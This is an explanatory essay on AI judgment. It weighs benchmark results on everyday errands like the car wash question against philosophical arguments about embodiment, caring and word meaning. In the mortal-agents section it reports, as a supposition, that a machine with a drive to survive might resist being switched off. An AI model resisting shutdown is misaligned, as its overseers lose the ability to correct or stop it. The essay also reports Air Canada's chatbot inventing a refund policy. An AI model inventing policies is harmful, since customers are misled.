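The careful choice is the one that satisfies the requirement, such as driving to the car wash. Selectivity is the rate at which a model makes the careful choice when the requirement applies, minus the rate when it does not. A perfect score is 1. A model that always makes the careful choice scores 0, as does any other model that ignores whether the requirement applies. GPT-5.4 made the careful choice 92% of the time when the requirement applied and 31% of the time when it did not, so its selectivity was 0.61.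 The human raters scored about 0.87.

| | Careful choice, requirement applies | Careful choice, requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the raters, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The other nine models scored lower, but for three of them the margin of error also includes the raters' score. The raters' score overstates ordinary human judgment, because their answers were also used to drop scenarios on which people disagreed, which made people look more consistent than they are. The best models of July 2026 were therefore at least close to people on this test, while GPT-5.4 and several others were clearly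 behind.

All ten models were more likely to make the careful choice when it wasn't needed than to miss it when it was. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but made the careful choice in 18% of the cases where nothing called for it. It ranked fourth of the ten, but would have ranked first if the test had left out the version of each scenario where the careful choice wasn't needed.

Models did worst in scenarios like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination. On average, they made the careful choice 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other type of requirement. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. When Opper asked four models a reworded car wash question, GPT-5.4 again got it wrong by recommending walking, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended taking the car.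 The question was famous by July, so some models may have learned its answer in training, which would make these scores too high.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness with HOB, their larger and less carefully controlled set of 500 questions. Fourteen models correctly answered 84% of the questions with a hidden requirement, but only 62% of those where an object had to be at the destination. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70% when the misleading detail was strong to 84% when it was weak, much as one would expect from the distance curves.

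AI graders can make the opposite mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers to CORE-100, with a note describing the scenario's hidden requirement. In scenarios edited to remove that requirement, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the note, it graded every answer correctly. Scores on such tests can therefore depend heavily on what information the grader is given.

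### Impossible errands

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on a test called SaliTrap. Each of its 1,145 questions describes a plan that cannot work, surrounded by practical detail. In one, a student lists three exam marks and the price of tutoring, and plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam whose results are already out. Another is about how many trips it takes to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. The average question contains six distracting numbers. To pass, a model must point out that the plan is impossible, without going on to do the calculation.

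The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of these traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, and eight models avoided fewer than 30%. The models did worse on questions that contained more numbers.

Wu and colleagues chose the questions for their power to make models fail, so these scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Their software rewrote each question repeatedly, tried the versions on four strong models, and kept versions that made them fail. The final test covered 12 models, including those four. Wu and colleagues give no human scores, and people might also do badly on some of the questions. The funnel question reads like a school exercise, and pupils learn not to object when a sum contains something silly. Another question describes an expedition in a magnetic field of 15,000 gauss that extends for 2 kilometres, and some people may not know that this is about the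 strength inside a hospital MRI scanner. SaliTrap does show that strong models have many weaknesses of this kind.

In many of the failures, the response mentioned the problem early on and then did the calculation anyway. Wu and colleagues took such responses from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact, such as whether a funnel can hold sand, without mentioning the errand. At least 90% of the time, the model correctly explained that the thing was impossible. They conclude that the errand keeps the models from using knowledge they have.

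That is plausible for the responses they followed up, which had already mentioned the problem. It does not follow for responses that never mentioned it, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and 60% of DeepSeek-R1's. The difficulty that Li and colleagues identified also applies here, because every plan in SaliTrap is impossible and a model that called everything impossible would get full marks. When Wu and colleagues told GLM-5.1 to check first whether a task was possible, it avoided 57% of the traps instead of 26%. Without some possible errands for comparison, nobody can tell how much of this gain came from better judgment and how much from a greater tendency to call any task impossible.

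### Other tests and newer models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tried to test the frame problem directly with a prompt that lists ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, flashing windows and a building that might collapse, and asks which of them affect the route to a library. ChatGPT o3 did best of 13 models, averaging 53.6 out of 60 points. The design is too weak to support much of a conclusion, because it uses one prompt and five runs per model, and the grader was ChatGPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested. The prompt also reduces the city to ten facts, so the test doesn't require a model to work out which facts to consider in the first place.

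An assistant in real use often has to recognise that it doesn't yet know enough to act. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) simulates a driver who makes incomplete or ambiguous requests to an in-car assistant with 58 tools for jobs such as navigation and charging. The assistant should ask a question or look up the missing information. In January 2026, even the leading models did this consistently in fewer than half of the ambiguous tasks, because they acted too soon.

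Nobody appears to have published results on the car wash question, CORE-100 or SaliTrap for any model released since August 2026. The scores above therefore don't cover GPT-6 Astra or its current rivals, and may well be out of date.

SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording, has more recent scores. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that in November 2025 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4%, while people averaged 83.7%. Doroshenko's June 2026 round-up of AI rankings listed Claude Fable first with 81.9%. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

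That is above the human average, but the average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, the margin of error is at least about five percentage points, so the two scores are too close to tell which is higher. A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure whether a model can come up with the possible answers itself. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question comes with six, and the car wash question offers only walking or driving. Still, a rise of ten points in ten months suggests that models are getting better at questions designed to mislead them.

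### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Models make most of these errors despite knowing the relevant facts. Each time Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the bare question by recommending walking to the car wash, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. The follow-up question was leading, but it gave the model no new facts about cars.

Jo also prevented most of the errors by telling the model to write down the situation, task, action and result before recommending anything. The model then recommended driving in 17 of 20 attempts, far more often than when Jo told it where the car was. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those attempts, and in terms of the person in the three failures.

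The order matters because each new word depends on the text so far. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the same instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 attempts. Jo then added the instructions to a commercial interview coach's much longer prompt, which also included the instruction to "lead with specifics". With one user profile, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 attempts, and with another it never did. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there.

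Jo did not test errands for which walking is right, so some of the improvement could come from a general push towards driving. Li and colleagues checked for this on CORE-100. They tried three similar instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Another instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model made the careful choice far too often. Jo's record of how the model described the task is better evidence that it was using the requirement, at least on this one question.

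Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal values whether the hidden requirement applied. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, but the strength of the signal it detected had little connection with the models' answers.

The researchers then copied internal values from a run in which the prompt stated the requirement into a run in which it did not. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 but had only a small effect when the requirement was absent. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. The copying experiment is good evidence that Qwen3-14B can use the information when something makes it prominent enough. The probe is weaker evidence because it may have picked up other differences in wording, since the scenarios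 come from HOB, where the two versions of a question usually differ by much more than the requirement.

People also fail to use what they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Rapidata's respondents surely knew a car wash needs a car. So a wrong answer to the car wash question does not by itself show that a model's judgment differs in kind from a person's.

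Some of the errors look unlike human ones. In about a tenth of the failures in Jo's first study, the model's answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. Many SaliTrap responses similarly contain a correct objection followed by a page of pointless arithmetic. A person might well recommend walking after overlooking the car, but would be unlikely to do so just after mentioning it. Training may be partly responsible, since developers train models to do what users ask, and a user who asks for a calculation seems to want one.

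These errors support the objection that current systems are limited, but not the claim that no machine could judge what matters. The same instructions that worked 85% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked every time on its successor, and at least one model is already about as selective as the people who rated CORE-100. Critics who think a machine's judgment must differ from a person's have a better argument, which is that the tests leave out what happens when someone acts on a judgment. A person who walks to a car wash to wash their car will notice on arriving, if not before, that they needed to bring the car, but a chatbot that recommends walking doesn't make the trip and can't discover the mistake that way.

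## Does judging what matters require a living body?

Someone who walks to a car wash without their car minds the wasted trip because they wanted the car clean, while a chatbot that recommends walking loses nothing. This difference is central to an argument by Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They use "relevance realization" to mean picking out what matters, which they think every organism does, from bacteria to people. One of them, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, introduced the idea in 2012 to explain how people think.

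Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms live in a large world, where nobody has specified the problems in advance, while algorithms exist in a small world, where somebody has. A creature in a large world has to pick out what is relevant to it, and nothing is relevant to a system without goals of its own. In their view, such goals come from an organism's work of keeping itself alive. No algorithm can fully capture that work, so cognition, which grows out of it, is not computation. They conclude that purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people are impossible, and call the hope of building them a "pipe dream".

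### Large worlds and small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished small from large worlds in 1954. In a large world, clues are scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and no list covers everything that might matter. What matters also depends on the creature. A paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but the paramecium is so small that it has to drill through the water as if through syrup. The porpoise, which has a streamlined body and flippers, hardly notices the water's stickiness.

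Jaeger and colleagues, like Wheeler, point out that rules of thumb do not solve the relevance problem, because a creature must assess the situation before it can know which rule to use. They think an algorithm never faces this difficulty, because its programmer has already specified the problem, the form of the data and the permitted operations.

That is true of a chess program, but less clearly so of a program connected to a camera. If the camera has a million pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has about 2.4 million digits. A programmer who fixes this format has not decided what any image shows or which parts of it matter. Organisms have fixed formats too. A bacterium's receptors respond to a limited range of chemicals, and it steers by changing how often it tumbles, yet Jaeger and colleagues count it as living in a large world. People often give programs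 poorly defined problems, even though the steps a program carries out are always well defined. The car wash question, for example, left out the most important requirement, and some programs still answered it correctly.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, answers that even the subtlest patterns a program learns were already in its data, so its model of the world is the only world it has. This fairly describes a program that learns once from a fixed collection of text, but a program that acts keeps getting new data that its designers do not control. If a robot pushes a cup off a table, what its camera records next depends on the cup and the floor. Being a program therefore does not by itself exclude a system from a large world. To exclude machines, Jaeger and colleagues also need their claim about goals.

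### Whose goals?

On their account, a feature of a situation is relevant to a creature if it helps or hinders the creature's goals. If nothing is good or bad for a system, nothing can be relevant to it. Programs do pursue goals, but Jaeger argues that these always come from outside the program, even a goal as general as continuing a piece of text.

This shows that relevance depends on a goal, but not that the goal has to belong to whoever is judging. An assistant who books flights for an employer has to know that a 6 a.m. departure matters to someone who hates mornings, even if she loves them herself. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the assistant can do this only because she has goals of her own and knows what having them is like. People may rely on that, but the car has to be at the car wash no matter who wants it clean, so a system could work this out from the errand alone.

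*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) turns relevance realization into a procedure with a goal supplied from outside. The paper's software, R3Con, answers questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to process at once. In one example, the question is how many people Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay, and the documents are the letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings that make up Bram Stoker's novel. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm of a ship. To recognize the corpse as one of Dracula's victims, a reader must connect the report with the ship's log, in which the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel.

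R3Con first has a language model write a note on what each document contributes to the question. The model then rereads each document with its notes on all the others, but without its earlier note on that one, so that it can reinterpret the document from scratch. Next, it designs a table or other structure to suit the question and fills it in from the documents. Finally, it writes and runs code to work out the answer.

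R3Con found all 13 of Dracula's victims, which none of nine rival methods did. Theologitis and colleagues also tested it on two benchmarks, CorpusQA and Loong, which ask questions about collections of real documents such as financial reports. These scores all come from the same fairly small language model:

| | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| Best rival method | 50.8% | 29.0% |
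| R3Con without the notes | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| R3Con without the structure | 63.2% | 33.0% |

R3Con led by 27 points on the financial documents in CorpusQA but by almost nothing on the legal cases in Loong. On CorpusQA, it also did about as well as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the much stronger model Claude Sonnet 5 (71% against 70%), at a cost of $439 rather than $1,625.

The notes clearly help, but the evidence that rereading helps is weaker. Theologitis and colleagues report that using fewer rounds reduces accuracy only slightly, and in the first round the model has no notes on other documents. On these benchmarks, most of the benefit may come from asking what each document contributes to the question, rather than from the repeated reinterpretation that is central to the theory. The benchmarks also supply every question, so the results cannot show what a system would do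 with goals of its own. In the Dracula example, however, a program with a borrowed goal does discover that a detail matters, even though nothing in the detail itself indicates this.

### How a cell keeps itself going

Jaeger and colleagues trace an organism's goals to autopoiesis, a system's production of itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the 1970s. A cell makes proteins and other large molecules from its food. The proteins fold and fit together properly only in the right chemical conditions, which the cell maintains by controlling what passes through its membrane. It does this with proteins it has made. Each of these processes depends on the others, and if they stop, the cell dies. A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter and energy flow through it, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't make the wax it burns.

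This gives a cell something at stake without requiring it to have a mind, whereas a program can sit unused on a disk for years and be no worse off. Sugar helps keep a bacterium alive and so is good for it, while poison is bad for it. The bacterium swims towards sugar because its ancestors survived by doing so, but this can be a mistake, since there may be something dangerous where the sugar is most concentrated.

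On this view, giving a program a robot body is not enough. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, defines embodiment as having a physical form and depending on one's surroundings to exist. Bruiger adds that a robot might one day repair itself, but an animal is made of cells that also maintain themselves.

This account plausibly explains why anything matters to living things, but it explains much less about how people judge relevance at a dinner table or a chessboard, where survival is rarely at stake. Jaeger treats suicide and self-sacrifice as exceptions to the rule that organisms try to stay alive, and explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives or others of the same species. But someone can spend forty years studying Etruscan grammar for reasons that have nothing to do with survival, suicide or self-sacrifice.

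Organisms, like programs, did not choose their first goals. Natural selection gave bacteria their attraction to sugar, much as training gives a program its objective. But a bacterium stays alive by reaching sugar, whereas a program gains nothing by answering a question. This is a good reason to say that the bacterium's goal is its own, but it does not show that having its own goal makes the bacterium better at telling what matters.

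*Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* objects to the stronger view that mind and life are the same thing, because that view rules out artificial minds just for having the wrong biology. The paper describes an alternative that builds agency directly out of sensing and moving, without the biological foundation. Jaeger and colleagues do not equate mind with life, since they think bacteria are too simple to have cognition. But they hold that only living things can realize relevance, so the objection applies to them unless they can show what a machine could not do without being alive.

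### Uses that nobody has listed

Jaeger and colleagues base their argument on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings let a creature do. A cat flap, for example, lets a cat through but not its owner. Affordances, goals and abilities keep changing one another. When a toddler learns to climb, the bookcase becomes a way to reach the biscuits on top, getting the biscuits becomes a goal, and the toddler now has a reason to learn to climb down. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that new possibilities arise as creatures act, so nobody can list them all beforehand.

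In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) apply this to the uses of objects. They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, that algorithms therefore cannot deal with them, and that only organisms can exploit new ones. They conclude that true AGI is out of reach for AI research in its current algorithmic form. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, likes to illustrate the point with a story about engineers inventing the tractor. Their engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis they put it on. Then one of them noticed that the engine block was big and rigid enough to serve as the chassis, with everything else hung off it, a use that nobody would have listed beforehand.

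The story supports the claim that no list of uses is complete, but the engineer had no complete list either. The engineer knew that a chassis has to be rigid and that the block was rigid. A program that has both facts can compare them without a list of uses, so the lack of a complete list is a problem only for programs that choose uses from a list.

Roli and colleagues could reply that a programmer still has to decide which properties the program will compare. *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023) provides an example. A simulated agent learned about one property of tools in one room and a second property in another. A third room required a tool with both, and the agent combined what it had learned to "invent" one. But the researchers had built the agent to represent tools by those two properties, so the new tool was already among the possibilities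 they had defined.

Language models have more freedom, because they can describe an object in any words that people use. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) sets them twenty problems, such as how to hammer in a nail without a hammer. A saucepan would work, while a saw and a screwdriver are tempting wrong answers because people associate them with hammers. For *CreativityBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find new uses for objects, researchers have a language model write six uses for each part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, and describe when each would fail. Tests like these need an answer key, so they show only whether a model can find a use that a person or another model has already thought of. The claim that only organisms can exploit new affordances would be disproved if a program, like the tractor engineer, found a good use that nobody had thought of.

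### What a formal description leaves out

Jaeger and colleagues rely heavily on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen for their claim that no algorithm can fully capture an organism. In a cell, enzymes and other components drive the production of new components, and each of these producers is itself produced by others in the same cell. Rosen argued that no algorithm can completely describe a system with this kind of closed circle. Jaeger and colleagues call this a conjecture, but they also say that Rosen showed it rigorously, which would make it a theorem.

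Computers can handle some kinds of circular dependence. In the mutualist model of intelligence, each of three abilities depends on the other two, and simple algebra gives their final levels. Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can handle feedback, but they argue that the parts of a cell bring one another into existence, so none can start working until the others are there.

Some researchers look for simple versions of self-maintenance in cellular automata, which are grids of squares that a computer updates by fixed rules. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, patterns called gliders hold together as they move across the grid. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* describes a search for rules that also let a pattern withstand disturbances, which it could do only by sensing and reacting to them. Such a pattern would maintain itself in a completely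 specified world, but unlike a cell, it would not have to find food.

Even if every algorithm leaves something out, the missing part may not matter for the task at hand. No program captures the atmosphere completely, but farmers can still plan a harvest by the forecast. Jaeger and colleagues concede that programs can mimic relevance realization superficially and in part, but they think a program cannot solve a problem unless its rules already contain that problem, at least implicitly. That limit rests on their claim that programs exist in small worlds. Their claim that no algorithm captures an organism completely doesn't establish which tasks need the missing part. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) makes a related point against a different argument, that being unable to model the human mind perfectly with current mathematics would be a practical difficulty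 and not a logical impossibility.

A machine could also do the same job without imitating an organism. Bruiger warns that a shared word can hide important differences, as when people say that both a baseball player and a pitching machine "pitch". The machine has no wish to win and feels no soreness, but it still throws balls that the batter has to hit.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In a 2023 paper, Jaeger lists seven features of general intelligence and accepts that algorithms can manage three: reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The others are common sense, coping with ambiguity, creating new ways to represent knowledge, and setting one's own goals. If setting one's own goals is essential, then a machine that did every job in the economy on request would not be an AGI, though it would easily meet the standard in OpenAI's charter. Researchers can test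 for common sense, however, and the best models of July 2026 did about as well as the human raters on the everyday errands in CORE-100. So Jaeger and colleagues could be right that cognition is not computation but wrong about what computers will be able to do.

### Machines that do not care

Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers do not care about anything. He thought that understanding what people say requires a sense of what is at stake for them, and that a system with nothing at stake could not have that sense. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, draws a related distinction between judgment and "reckoning", the kind of calculation that computers do well. As Jaeger and colleagues summarize his view, any description of the world is partial, and to care is to take responsibility for one's description and stand by it, which sometimes requires great sacrifice.

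Suppose a hospital chart lists a patient as stable, but the patient turns grey. A nurse who is committed to the patient will stop trusting the chart, while a program that only calculates from the chart will keep relying on it.

Caring could be important here because it makes the nurse more likely to notice, or because it makes the judgment her own, so that she deserves the credit or the blame. There is some evidence that feelings improve people's judgment. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who could still reason logically but had lost the bodily signals that normally guide decisions. Bakshi (2026) notes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that these patients made systematically poor decisions. This is good evidence about how human brains work, but a machine might reach good decisions in another way. Caring is also not enough to make someone competent. A frightened parent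 may care far more about a sick child than the doctor does and still miss the important symptom.

A language model can make fewer of the errors that look like indifference without being given anything to care about. Some SaliTrap responses mention an impossibility and then do the arithmetic anyway, but GLM-5.1 avoided many more of those traps once researchers told it to check first whether the task was possible.

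If competence depends on caring, machines that do not care should keep failing at some identifiable kind of task, perhaps noticing that a record is wrong when nobody has asked them to check it. If caring only makes a judgment one's own, machines could match people at every task and Haugeland would still be right that they do not care. It would then be hard to hold a machine responsible for its decisions.

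### Agents that can die

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), including Damasio, propose building artificial agents that are vulnerable and mortal. They start from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. When such a program fails at a game, the game usually restarts and the program is unharmed. Events in a simulated world could damage a vulnerable agent's senses, its limbs or the process that chooses its actions. A mortal agent could also enter states that allow no recovery and no restart.

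An agent like this has to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure those options by empowerment, roughly how much the agent's actions can influence what happens later. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If an injury leaves it only two, it has 1 bit. A dead agent has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because it can no longer affect what happens.

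Christov-Moore and colleagues expect that an agent trying to stay empowered for a long time would have to learn how its world works, because tricks that suit a single task would soon fail. They also expect it to start looking after others, because others can increase or reduce its options.

They outline a framework without testing it, but they cite earlier simulations in support. In one set, agents that tried to keep as many future paths open as possible went straight to food when their energy was low and explored when it was not, although they got no reward for surviving. One of these agents shared its world with a "pet", and when its calculations included the pet's possible movements as well as its own, it gave up some of its freedom to let the pet move around more. In another study, two agents each had to keep their bodies in balance to survive. An agent helped its partner only when its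 own drive included the partner's needs, and observing the partner's condition was not enough.

That last result counts against the proposal, because sharing a dangerous world did not make the agents care for each other until the researchers built the partner's needs into the agent's own. An agent might also increase its options by taking them from others. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that this usually backfires in the long run, but that must depend on how much the agent needs the others. They also acknowledge that a machine with a drive to survive might resist being switched off. Bruiger similarly warned in 2021 that an AI with true embodiment would have a will of its own.

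Jaeger would not consider such systems true agents even if they worked, because he thinks no algorithm can be one, with or without a robot body. He predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory.

### Which kind of body?

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, accept that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the human body. Even quantum mechanics uses ideas from bodily experience, such as waves and particles, and people find it hardest where no such idea is available. But they argue that a good concept of intelligence in general would leave room for agents with very different bodies or none. They also think it should not matter how an agent produces intelligent behaviour.

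This is a good reply to anyone who requires a human body or living cells. But Pothos and Widdows weaken it by naming embodiment as one of four elements of intelligence, along with invention, inference and self-awareness. They argue that a body creates needs and lets an agent check its beliefs against the world. They think chatbots lack curiosity because they have no needs. This is hard to reconcile with allowing for intelligence that has no body at all.

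Bakshi concludes that the strong claim about embodiment, that a system without a body cannot have general intelligence, goes beyond the evidence. Bakshi does accept a moderate claim, that bodily experience provides structures of thought that a system cannot get from language alone. The moderate claim is a limitation objection, because a later system might get those structures from cameras, touch sensors and practice at moving things. Evidence that people's concepts draw on bodily experience is not enough to support it, since a machine might arrive at equivalent concepts in another way.

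Bakshi also points out that human beings are the only known example of general intelligence. Observing a single example is not enough to show which of its features are necessary for general intelligence. Humans have living bodies, but they also need sleep, and few people think an intelligent machine would need to sleep.

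## Does a system that uses words aptly interpret them?

Suppose a guest says it's cold in here, and a machine without a body or needs of its own offers to shut the window. The machine has used words aptly, but it is harder to say whether it has interpreted the remark. Three well-known arguments, each about somebody who has only symbols to work with, conclude that using words aptly is not enough for understanding.

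### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines sitting in a closed room with a rule book written in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. Searle cannot read them, but he uses the rules to match their shapes to other shapes, which he copies out in reply. The rules work so well that the people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the answers. Someone could therefore carry out every step of a program without understanding a word, and Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

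Searle was arguing against what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that "weak AI" claims only that computers simulate thought. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he denied that a program could be enough. He held that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's. His argument assumes that if the person in the room does not understand Chinese, nothing else there does. He also grants that the program performs perfectly.

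In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could be about anything. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would go from entry to entry without ever reaching a horse or a cup of tea. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is whatever connects words or internal states to the things they are about. He assumed that no number of relations between symbols could supply this connection. But he thought engineers could solve the problem by linking some of the symbols to what a machine's sensors detect. This makes his a limitation objection, unlike Searle's, which is an impossibility objection to programs.

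The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. Then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her, that she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus cannot help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller assume that meaning connects the form of words to something outside language that a speaker wants to convey. They conclude that a learner given only the form cannot discover what it is connected to.

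Unlike Searle's argument, this one predicts a visible failure. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model of the time, and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, presumably because, unlike the octopus, they have learned from many people who wrote about bears. The prediction has therefore failed for emergencies that people have described, though it might hold for one that nobody has. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also makes a concept objection, that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.

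### The whole room, and the use of words

The best-known answer to Searle is the systems reply. The person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if the person does not. No single brain cell understands Chinese either. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally. The person would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

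Defenders of the systems reply can question that last step. Suppose someone tells the memoriser, in a note written in Chinese, that the building is on fire. The memoriser works through the rules, writes a fitting answer about taking the stairs, and stays in the chair. This looks like a failure to understand, but we would also expect it if a second mind were running in the same head and controlled only the writing hand.

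Intuitions about rule books are a poor guide here because the rule book would be enormous. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had over 100 billion adjustable values, and producing a word takes roughly two steps of arithmetic for each value. A person doing one step a second would need more than 6,000 years per word. The systems reply shows that Searle cannot settle whether such a system understands anything by noting that the person doesn't, though it doesn't show that the system does.

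Another reply draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who suggested in 1953 that the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use in the language. Harnad's dictionary contains definitions but few examples of words in use, whereas a language model learns from billions of sentences in which people complain, bargain and apologise. If meaning is use, a system that uses "cold" correctly in enough situations has nothing more to learn about what the word means.

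One difficulty is that relations between words may fit more than one world. A table of the distances between cities determines the shape of a map, but the mirror image of that map fits the table equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make a similar point about language in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They accept that relations may be the whole meaning of words like "and" and "or", which don't refer to anything. For "uranium", they argue, something must also explain why the relations fit this world and not another.

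A different objection is that using words involves taking responsibility for them. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that someone who makes a claim can be asked for reasons and held to it, while a language model is only a tool that people use when they make claims. One of their examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, which supports their point about responsibility. But the tribunal could hold the airline to the chatbot's words only because they stated a policy, so the words had meaning even though the commitment was the airline's.

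### Reference inherited from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain how words might get meaning without any contact with the world. In their example, ants in the sand happen to trace out the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A logic student called Luke, who has just learned Peano's name from a short and mistaken article, texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

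Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. If "Peano" meant whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would mean Gödel and the text would be true. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still say something false when they call an elm a beech. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

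The text that a language model learns from has this kind of history too. It consists of words that people were already using to refer to bears and sticks, although the octopus argument treats it as bare form. So a model's word "bear" could refer to bears even though the model has never seen one. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model counts as part of a community of speakers, and perhaps on whether it can intend, at least implicitly, to use words as the community does. They warn against requiring more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things without any theory of reference.

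Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a system's words have no meaning if it lacks intentions. For example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and thinks she means that. But what she said is false, because she meant the animal. If her intention determines what her words mean, then "bat" in the same sentence from a system without intentions means neither the animal nor the cricket bat. Deferring to the community's use of the word would not settle which one it means, since English speakers use "bat" for both.

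They extend the argument to all words, because any string of sounds could have meant something else and gets its meaning only from speakers' intentions and conventions. They accept that people can still learn true things from a chatbot's output.

The argument depends on the claim that language models have nothing that functions as an intention. A model's internal values for "bat" vary with the surrounding words, often in a way that distinguishes the animal from the cricket bat, and this difference affects what the model writes next. If it then mentions wings, it would be odd to insist that "bat" meant neither. Whether this internal state is an intention or only resembles one depends on what intentions are. Some philosophers think they require consciousness or goals of one's own.

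Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a system's words can refer, the system may still understand very little of what it writes, because reference requires very little. Luke, for example, can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

### Can training ground a model's words?

Coelho Mollo and Millière examine the model's internal workings instead. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, including links between words and sensory experience and links among words. They think Harnad's problem concerns referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved for language models.

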